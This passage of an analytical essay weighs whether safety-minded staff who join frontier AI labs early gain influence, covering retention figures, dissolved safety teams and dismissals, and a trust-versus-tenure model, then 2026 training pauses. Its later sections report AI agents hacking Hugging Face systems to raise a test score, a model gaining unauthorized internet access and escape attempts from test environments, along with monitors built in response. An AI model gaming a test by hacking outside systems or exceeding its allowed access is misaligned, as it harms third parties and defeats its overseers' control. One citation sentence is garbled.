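Over time, an employee builds a record of having been right, which is what made the payroll clerk persuasive. They also learn how the company works, including who makes which decisions and whom to call late in the evening. The engineers at Thiokol didn't know whom to call at NASA at that hour. Promotion can then turn an employee's informal influence into formal authority, and it doesn't always have to be into management. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that studies hiring, found that large technology companies increasingly give senior engineers who manage no one the scope that directors used to have.

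Anthropic's seven founders gained the most from being early because they secured their position through the terms of the company's shares, which nobody who joins now can do. Mowshowitz expects them to run the company more or less indefinitely, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust taking over only once enough of them have left.

Heidecke's career also shows how bad the timing can be. He had risen about as far as a safety specialist could, but he was leaving OpenAI by July 2026. Two months later, the company found that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so he missed the first decision of that kind.

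### How many people leave

SignalFire's 2025 data, reported in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, provide the most direct figures on retention. SignalFire counted how many people hired by the labs between 2021 and early 2023 still worked there two years later. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Zeki counted how many researchers and engineers each company hired for every one who left.

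| Company | Still there two years after joining | Yearly loss this implies | Hires for each person who left | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) | Not reported |

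These losses are not extreme. SignalFire puts turnover among engineers at large technology companies at about 9 per cent. But small yearly losses add up for someone who plans to wait. If the rates in the table held, 57 per cent of Anthropic's recruits and 37 per cent of OpenAI's would still be there after five years.

The number of people hired for each one who leaves mostly reflects a company's growth, so it is a poor measure of loyalty. Suppose Anthropic began a year with 100 researchers, grew by 152 per cent and hired 22 people for each one who left. It would have hired about 159 and lost about 7. The same calculation for OpenAI gives a loss of about 21. Both results are fairly close to the yearly losses in the table, although the calculation mixes an average growth rate with a ratio for one year.

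Other counts differ. OODA Loop cites a 2025 SignalFire figure of only 2.68 engineers hired for each one Anthropic lost, so the ratio seems to depend heavily on which jobs are counted. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and too young for anyone to judge their retention well.

A bigger problem is that none of these figures separates safety staff from other staff, and the one count that does is much worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to April 2024, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. He said about 16 remained by August 2024. People had left slowly and steadily during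 the year, he said, "sort of individually giving up".

If the 14 left over eight months, the group was losing members at a rate of 61 per cent a year, more than three times the rate for OpenAI as a whole. The count is one former employee's estimate, and it covers a small group in an unusually bad year. Still, a concerned insider would most want to be in place during a bad year, and people who share a worry are likely to leave at the same time.

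Some people who leave one lab join another. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder on Kokotajlo's list of departures, went to Anthropic, as did Jan Leike, who had led much of OpenAI's alignment work. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to move to Anthropic than Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI. People who move keep their expertise and reputation, but they have to earn the trust of new managers. If the most worried people gather at one company, fewer remain at the others, and Shlegeris's reasoning about the ten people on the inside suggests that each one adds most at those other companies.

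Lab leaders leave or change jobs too. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over operations. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left that month after 27 years at Google. An adviser who had spent years earning Hassabis's trust would still have it, but Hassabis would no longer be running the lab.

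### Teams that companies dissolve

An employee can also stay at the company but lose the role that mattered. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had at times struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to the share of computing power it was promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it.

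Greenblatt and Shah disagreed over whether ten safety staff at a careless company would get 3 per cent of its computing power or 0.3 per cent. The Superalignment team had a public promise of 20 per cent, a co-founder in charge and an employer that described the problem as urgent, but it had no way to make the company keep the promise. Such a promise gives a team only informal influence unless someone outside the management can enforce it.

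Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the people who remained had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. They kept their jobs and some of their research but lost a leader with direct access to the top of the company. For decisions made just before transformative AI, that access may have mattered more than the jobs and research they kept.

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff again in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Stan notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Safety staff may hear about problems sooner under this structure because they work closer to the people training a model. But a safety researcher who wants to delay a training run has to persuade a manager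 who is also responsible for the research. Staff who get a new manager every year or so also have to keep earning trust again.

Then, around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who between them had about as much informal influence as such staff can expect. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's oversight bodies, describes their work. Korbak had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy. Wang had interned at OpenAI, led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, then returned to OpenAI in 2025 and helped to lead its work on safety cases. Balesni was talking with board members and senior executives about limits on models whose reasoning people cannot monitor.

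According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers deny leaking to the press and write that they followed the company's norms at the time, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

Even if OpenAI is entirely right, the case is relevant to the plan to join early and wait. Wang went from outside the company to a leading role within about a year, so a long wait was unnecessary. All three then lost their access at once, partly over dealings with outside organisations that they regarded as central to their jobs. They wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals also reduced the influence of remaining staff whom nobody had accused of anything.

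### Growth, and who gets to know

Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021, and most of the early employees came from the AI safety community. By November 2026 it had more than 5,000 staff. Three former employees and two other people who know the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Former employees may be more critical than those who stayed, and a spokesperson said that Anthropic remains true to its vision. But any company that grew this much would find it hard to keep its culture unchanged.

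Suppose 50 of a lab's 100 researchers are deeply worried about catastrophic risk, and the lab grows by 152 per cent a year, the rate Zeki found for Anthropic's research and engineering staff. After two years it has about 635 researchers. If all of the original 50 stay and no newcomer shares their worry, the worried share falls from half to 8 per cent. At DeepMind's growth rate of 27 per cent, it would be 31 per cent.

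Many newcomers do share the worry. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a 2026 petition, Pacing the Frontier, far more than the 30 or so who once worked on AGI safety there. Anthropic also tries to hire people who share it. The company reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). One candidate admitted to answering that they would not be happy. The question probably screens out few candidates who have had interview coaching, though they do learn from it what the company wants to be seen to value.

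Dario Amodei told an interviewer in February that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the company's culture, as Fortune reported. That should slow the culture's dilution, but it also makes the culture depend a good deal on one person.

Many of the newcomers have jobs where catastrophic risk rarely comes up. SignalFire found that frontier labs now have much the same mix of sales, marketing and design staff as large technology companies, and proportionally more people in recruiting, finance and legal work. The change in staff matters most for collective action. Over 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees could force the board to reinstate Sam Altman in 2023, but the same 700 people would be a minority at a company of 5,000.

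Growth also helps early arrivals by making long service rarer. At a company that grows by 152 per cent a year and loses nobody, half the staff have joined within the past nine months. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated the same median tenure for Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He also reasoned from the company's age and growth, so his estimate is not independent confirmation. With that growth rate and no departures, someone with two years' service has been there longer than about five in six colleagues. The early group's share of the vote shrinks, but each member becomes a rarer source of advice on how the company used to decide things and why.

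That knowledge is less useful if the company no longer tells early hires what it is deciding. Ivan Vendrov, who had a junior role at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, describes the company in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) as now "a massive organization with many silos and secrets". Anthropic promises to show its complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees. If the number is close to that minimum, about 4 per cent of staff see it. An early hire could therefore know less about the company's most dangerous model than a recent hire on a team with access.

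People worried about AI's risks sometimes impose secrecy themselves, so it isn't always a way of shutting them out. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile by The Information, reports that while Amodei was at OpenAI, he pushed for reviews of whether research was too dangerous to share and made many of his team's code repositories and message channels private. Insiders who support tight security for good reasons should expect it to apply to them too.

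### Leaders who have heard it before

An employee with full access can still become someone whose objections everybody expects, like the adviser President Johnson called "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". False alarms can cause this. According to the same profile, Amodei's safety team at OpenAI worried before the training of GPT-3 that the model might reach AGI, and this delayed a $1 billion investment by Microsoft for months. GPT-3 was not AGI. The team evidently had a lot of influence at that point. It is unknown whether it had less afterwards, but a manager whose plans were delayed by a false alarm has a reason to ask for better proof next time.

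Insiders can limit this damage by also saying when they were wrong, as Anthropic's red team did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their refusal to clear a model is more believable if they have cleared others.

Openly opposing the leadership does far more damage to a person's standing. Sutskever had been at OpenAI since its founding and was both its chief scientist and a director in November 2023, when he took part in dismissing Altman. He changed sides within days, but neither that nor his long service kept him on the board, and he left the company six months later.

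Kokotajlo thought the effects went well beyond Sutskever. He told Goldman that the company increasingly marginalised people who focused on AGI safety, that its communications and lobbying staff gained more say over what researchers could publish, and that Altman and Greg Brockman, the president, consolidated their power. He admitted he could not see what went on behind the scenes. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

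How much any employee can achieve also depends on whom the person in charge listens to. The profile that 凤凰网 translated describes Amodei as seldom listening to people outside a core circle, and some investors complained that even senior figures in the industry could not get through to him. But he listened to the red team in 2025. If both accounts are accurate, employees have influence if they are in the circle or have evidence that someone in it will pass on, and long service helps only to the extent that it leads to one of these.

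### Pay, colleagues and changed beliefs

Years at a company can change what a person believes, and someone whose beliefs have changed will not use their influence as they once intended. In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours reported that some experts warn people to always assume their workplace affects them psychologically. An employee might come to think safety is much less important because their colleagues think so, without hearing an argument that would have convinced them before they joined. 80,000 Hours considered this less of a danger at the leading labs because concern about the risks seemed to be growing there.

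However, staff may be more likely to change their beliefs about their own company than to lose their concern about risk. Kokotajlo warned Goldman about groupthink in which staff conclude that it is good for humanity if their own company wins the race to AGI. Someone can come to believe this and remain as frightened of AI as ever. They would go on doing careful safety work, but would argue for continuing when the decision came just before transformative AI.

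Vendrov recalls a small example of such persuasion. After a lunch at Anthropic's office, before he joined the company, he told one of the founders that the government would do nothing about AI until it was far too late. The founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely and that they trusted him. Vendrov now sees this as the moment he decided to join. The founder may have been right, but Vendrov seems to have been moved by confidence in someone whose connections he had no way to check.

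Amodei has spread his views more systematically, through essays, long internal memos and talks to all staff twice a month. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the Washington Post as saying that his writing and talks had established "a constellation of beliefs" at the company. This may well sustain alarm about AI among thousands of new employees. It could also give them a shared view of what a frightened person ought to do.

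Hubinger and Marks publicly hold views that are awkward for their employer, which is evidence against the crudest version of the worry. Their decision to stay at Anthropic is harder to interpret. They may be right that they can do the most good there, or the company may have influenced that judgement, and outsiders can't tell which. Comparing people who stay with people who leave doesn't settle it either, because those who disagree most may leave first, which would make the remaining staff seem to have changed their minds even if nobody had.

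Money works on the same judgement. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made hundreds of its employees millionaires, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*, them down. Amodei has reportedly worried about whether the company can keep people who are committed to its mission. On the day trading began, The Information published a newsletter by Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*

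Owning shares could make a concerned insider more or less willing to object. An early employee who has sold enough shares to live on can object more easily because they don't depend on the job. One who still holds most of their shares has a great deal to lose from a long pause. Kedrosky points out that newer staff may have received their shares at much higher prices, so a fall could wipe out most of their gains. He gives no figures, but Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and by 28 November its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion.

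Some staff try to reduce this pressure by pledging their shares to charity. A recruiter asked Vendrov whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity, as all the founders had. The founders have since committed to giving away 80 per cent of their wealth. A pledge lowers the personal stake, but a donor who plans to fund work on AI safety still has an unselfish reason to want a high share price.

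80,000 Hours suggests that staff spend time with people outside the lab who share their values, keep at least six to twelve months of living costs in savings, and regularly ask themselves whether they could still leave. It also advises people who are unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure not to take such jobs. Others could also copy Carlsmith, who published a long account of his views on Anthropic and his intentions there before he started. He and anyone else can now compare his later views with that account.

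Anthropic's staff now find it harder to keep up friendships outside the company. Before the listing, several prominent people in AI safety broke with the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An employee who hears this from old friends may take it as a useful correction or stop seeing them.

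### When AI does the work that earned the trust

Many safety staff earned their standing by being very good at technical work, and AI is taking over that work. Some people at Anthropic had not written any code themselves for about five months, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic employee's quote shows AI work has turned into a blur*. If only one person could fix a certain system, colleagues need that person less once a model can fix it in an afternoon. Detailed knowledge of the company's code also goes out of date faster when AI agents keep rewriting it.

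The labs still compete fiercely for some people. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that even as companies automate research, they place extraordinary value on the very few people who know how to direct it. METR's finding that models could not yet design useful new evaluations also suggests that this skill remains valuable. For now, a safety researcher who decides what to test and judges whether to believe the result should keep more influence than one who mainly runs the tests. It is doubtful that this advantage will last until the most important decisions, because those decisions concern AI that can replace research staff altogether.

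### A simple model of when to join

People hired early have more time to build trust but also more time to lose their positions, so there should be a best moment to join. A small calculation illustrates this trade-off, using invented numbers rather than data from any company.

Suppose that a new employee's trust after t years is 1 − e^(−kt), where 1 means all the trust they could ever have. A higher k means that trust builds faster. With k = 1, they have 63 per cent of it after one year and 86 per cent after two. Suppose also that the chance of still being in a useful position after t years is e^(−ht), where h covers every way of losing it, from resignation to a reorganisation. Their expected influence on a decision t years after joining is the product:

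(1 − e^(−kt)) × e^(−ht)

The product is low at first because nobody trusts the newcomer yet, and low much later because the newcomer has probably gone. It peaks when another month adds exactly as much through trust as it takes away through the risk of losing the position, which happens at t = (1/k) ln(1 + k/h). With k = 1, the results are as follows:

| Rate of losing the position (h) | Chance of losing it within a year | Best time to join before the decision | Influence if they join then | Influence if they join five years before |
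|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10% | 2.3 years | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 26% | 1.5 years | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.75 years | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The lowest rate is roughly what SignalFire's figures imply for ordinary staff at Anthropic, and the highest is close to the pace at which OpenAI's AGI safety group shrank in 2024. The middle rate is a guess, set higher than the turnover at OpenAI because people can lose a useful position without leaving the company.

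In the middle case, expected influence peaks at slightly under 0.5. Timing matters little near the peak, since joining one or two years ahead gives about 0.47. But joining five years ahead is hardly better than joining three months ahead, which gives 0.21, even though the person spends almost five more years at the lab.

The advice to join early can still hold under different assumptions. If trust builds slowly (k = 0.3) and the risk of losing the position is the lowest in the table, the best time to join is more than four years before the decisions. Whether to join early therefore depends on how long trust takes to build and how stable the job is. Wang's quick rise and Heidecke's slower one suggest that k varies a lot between people.

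The calculation is also about joining, so it shouldn't be read as advice to leave. Someone who has been in place for three years has survived the early risk and earned trust. If a decision is one year away and h is 0.3, their expected influence on it is 0.73, compared with 0.47 for someone who joins today.

Real careers differ from the model's assumptions in several ways. People don't know when the decision will come, so it may make sense to join earlier than the formula suggests in case it comes soon. The risk of losing a position is not constant, and seems to rise sharply after a power struggle or a reorganisation. Employees also have some control over this risk, since someone determined to stay can put up with more than most people. Trust and job security are also linked, because an objection that earns one manager's trust may persuade another to get rid of the employee.

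Promotion is a more serious omission. The model assumes that influence peaks at full trust, but a person who becomes head of safety or joins a review council gains formal authority that trust alone can't provide. If promotion takes five years and is worth several times as much as full trust, waiting for it could be the right choice even with a high risk of never getting it. But some jobs carry formal authority from the start. Frances Kelsey had it in her first month at the FDA.

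The model also assumes that every newcomer starts with no trust, which is untrue of people who join late in senior roles. Lilian Weng was head of safety systems at OpenAI before Heidecke, then left and co-founded another AI company, Thinking Machines. In the summer of 2026, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). If so, she missed about two years of reorganisations and returned to work on the subject of the most important late decisions, among people who already knew her work.

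Few people could do the same, since Weng had earned her reputation at OpenAI. Wang and Balesni are perhaps more useful examples, because they had built much of their reputations at a government institute and at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies misalignment. Someone choosing between a junior job at a lab now and several years of respected safety work outside it might have more influence on an important decision if they do the outside work first, provided that labs are still hiring by then.

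## What happened when such decisions came up in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training some models, Anthropic delayed training its next one, and more than a thousand industry employees asked for help in slowing down. Insiders took part in nearly all of this, but the most influential were often chief executives and founders. The employee whose resignation drew the most attention had worked on pretraining rather than on a safety team.

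### What the staff asked for in July

Lab leaders were discussing a slowdown before their staff signed anything. On 4 June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote that the world would be better off if it could slow or temporarily stop AI development. OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must decide the rules. Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent a joint pause.

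The question became more urgent when OpenAI's models, trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that this and similar incidents prompted the staff statement. On 29 July the *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) website listed 1,171 employees of frontier companies as signatories, and the number later passed 1,300.

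They asked only that the US government back international work on the technical methods and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down, or the government to order a slowdown. They argued that the world may need more time, that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier together. John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went further in a personal comment, saying he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

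The petition was unusual because people with formal authority signed it too. They included Amodei and two of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, as well as Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours. Szilard's 1945 petition had to get past a general who disagreed with it, whereas Amodei presumably needed no persuading, since he had signed the statement himself.

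The statement may still have had an effect. Schulman signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A worry is common knowledge when everyone shares it, knows that the others share it, and knows that the others know. A head of research who privately favours a slower pace may keep quiet for fear of being the only one, but that fear largely disappears once a thousand colleagues and several rivals have signed. Because this effect depends on having many signatories and well-known names, an employee could contribute to it in their first week.

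### Pauses after the break-ins

Axios reported on 30 July that Altman had called the Hugging Face incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

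Anthropic described its own pauses on 1 September. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after several incidents, and had also briefly stopped its in-house tests. For several weeks it suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks and tools that a model practises with. Most of this training had resumed by the time of the announcement, but a few high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand or improve the monitoring.

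About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams. Pretraining researchers took on security work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

The incidents explain the pauses better than the staff statement does, though some people in the industry credited the statement. Both companies stopped the kinds of training and testing in which the incidents had occurred, whereas the signatories had asked a government for ways to slow the whole field. Nolan reports that Anthropic began moving engineers to security work in April, three months before the statement, and Altman attributed OpenAI's pause to the breach. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for the statement, but also hoped that the companies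 would act "proactively" next time, suggesting that they had not done so this time.

Staff probably had more effect on how the companies used the pauses. OpenAI introduced monitoring designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Work like this supports the view that insiders help mainly through their daily jobs, though it became a priority only after a shock.

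The breach showed how little insiders can know about their own company's models. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company discovered this only after the Hugging Face hack. Until then, even a trusted employee with a right to refuse could not have objected, because nobody had noticed the problem.

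OpenAI paused again on 20 September. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. This pause covered more work than the August one, although the incident behind it seems to have been milder. OpenAI's leaders may have become more willing to stop. Early in September, Pachocki, the chief scientist, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Having said this publicly, he would have found it awkward to keep training after another containment failure.

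If the companies had paused only because of outside pressure, they would probably have resumed as soon as pausing became expensive. Anthropic seems to have had a more serious purpose, since its security criteria required staff to finish a task before they could return, whereas OpenAI set the length of its August pause in advance. Steven Adler told Nolan that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the field needed predictable, verifiable pacing rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". An employee who happens to be in the right place can influence an improvised decision, but a fixed rule would depend less on such luck.

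### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out (quoted in Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Coxon had worked on pretraining and was not one of the safety staff. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead safety teams, publicly backed some of what Coxon said but stayed.

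Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI development on 12 September, days after the resignation. Coxon probably did not cause the essay, since Anthropic had promised at the start of the month to say more about pacing in the coming weeks, but may have hurried it or sharpened its tone. Hubinger and Marks made the warning harder to ignore, because a company cannot so easily attribute a departing employee's criticism to a grievance when its head of alignment science agrees and keeps his job.

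In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that in six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

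He also explains that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because studying the models of that time for longer would have taught researchers little about the alignment problems to come. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Delay was also valuable in the thalidomide case because new evidence arrived while Frances Kelsey held the drug back.

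Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work among their staff. Companies and governments in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and those governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

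Trent reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with the essay within hours. Altman had already been open to a slowdown in July. Agreeing also committed none of them to anything, since the proposal bound only Anthropic.

Critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Trent regards its warnings of catastrophe as marketing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, but objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In the newsletter post introducing that piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He also argued that bank supervisors, whom Amodei had compared to his evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

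Amodei says that evidence changed his mind. Axios notes that Anthropic had previously argued there was no immediate need to pause while its guardrails were working. Over the summer, he saw Anthropic's research speed up, and METR investigated the incident at OpenAI. This fits Greenblatt's view that ordinary employees are more likely to influence leaders with findings than with pressure. But some of the findings came from outsiders, and the best-documented influence on Amodei in these months is a breach at a rival company.

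### What Anthropic decided in November

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that more than two dozen sources had described internal debates at both companies about models far stronger than any on sale. One option was to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. Some insiders thought the control problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

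Six days later Amodei published his second essay, which announced several decisions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (forum user StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph on pretraining. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the paragraph on release and internal use, and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes the rest.

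| Activity | Decision | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the next frontier model | Start in January instead of November | At least six weeks, and longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory | To improve the security of the weights and the quality of alignment |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Delay it and limit how staff use the model | No length given | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |
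| General release of new frontier models | Pause it, which puts back some launches | Until the misuse classifiers are better | The classifiers fell short of what more capable models require |
| Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Wait after training ends | 14 days, as an experiment | To study the model first |
| Smaller-scale research and development | Continue | Not applicable | It lets Anthropic make up part of the delay |

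Many news reports confused these decisions. Johnson wrote that Anthropic had delayed a model's public release, giving researchers six more weeks, but six weeks was the length of the pretraining delay. Nolan (2026) is headlined *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, although the article describes delayed training. The delayed model could not have been ready for release, because Anthropic had not begun to pretrain it. Eadicicco correctly reported that Anthropic had paused general releases, but that decision was separate from the pretraining delay. Customers could still use every model already on sale, including the two released on 9 November.

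Amodei did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the one with limited internal use is also one whose launch was delayed. The decision to limit internal use affects a system that already exists, so it may matter more in the short run than the better-known delay to pretraining.

Nolan reports that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most came from the teams that build and run its models. The 150 or so product engineers it had reassigned earlier were expected to go back once they met the security criteria. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), the work planned for the delay includes fixing vulnerabilities, setting up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive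 models, cleaning up training data and replacing outside software with the company's own.

### Why Anthropic delayed the training run

Rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption did not cause the delay. They spread over the last weekend of November, and a spokesperson had already mentioned the delay to Mills by 24 November. The company could have known of such a result earlier, but Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. The summer's incidents must still have had some effect, since in September he had urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it.

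Scheduling might also partly explain the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that if the company used the announcement as cover to race ahead, someone would blow the whistle. Ordinary employees could do this, because many of them would know if a large pretraining run had secretly begun. They would find it much harder to expose a delay that was real but would have happened anyway.

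Anthropic's safety framework may have contributed to the decision to delay. By 10 November the company had met its threshold for automated AI research, and the delay has much the same purposes as its plans for what to do after that. Those plans did not require a pause, and Amodei describes the step as voluntary, so the framework probably did not force the decision. But staff who had worked on the plans would have had a list of things to do with the six weeks.

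Amodei also had a political reason. The midterm elections that month had followed a broad backlash against AI, and the leader of the House Democrats had said that regulating it would be a top priority for their new majority. The second essay proposes a law that would let the government block dangerous training runs, and Amodei calls Anthropic's own steps a "demonstration of our belief in these principles". He can shape such a law more persuasively if Anthropic already follows part of it.

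The stock market listing on 19 November could have pushed him either way. New shareholders want products, but they also want a company that will not cause a disaster. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion, so it could afford to wait. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay. The rise cannot show why Anthropic delayed, because the company decided before it could see how investors would react. Other news may also have moved the price. Still, the rise makes the delay look less like a sacrifice by shareholders.

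Trouble at rival companies may have made the delay even less risky for Anthropic. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on the forum post, suggested that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. He also thought Chinese companies were falling behind because American labs had made it harder to train on their models' outputs. If he is right, Anthropic could now accept a delay that it might not have risked a year earlier. An insider who argued for a delay a year earlier could have failed even with the same evidence and the same listener.

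Amodei's views are the best-documented cause. He had signed the July statement and argued for a slowdown in September, and he shares formal authority over Anthropic's development plans. It is much less clear whether his staff influenced him. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how severe the risks were. People who had just persuaded their leaders to delay would be unlikely to say this. But these employees worked at more than one company, and some may have wanted far more than a six-week delay.

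Staff may have helped to convince Amodei over the preceding months, through test results, conversations and the public agreement of people like Hubinger. Or he may have reached the same conclusion from the same facts, and would have acted even if his staff had been less worried. Safety staff also had to judge whether the weights were secure enough and the classifiers good enough, and those judgements seem to have affected the details of the decision. The pause in releases depends directly on a finding that the classifiers were not good enough.

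### Are the steps too small?

Many critics who supported a slowdown thought Anthropic had done little to bring one about. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote AI 2027. His *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much time each measure would gain. The estimates are medians, and those for the waiting periods assume that Anthropic or the whole industry keeps observing the periods throughout the rapid growth in AI capabilities that the group expects.

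| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The figure is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei accepts that this research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. He seems to be describing how late the next model will be, while Lifland estimates when AI in general becomes dangerous, so both could be right.

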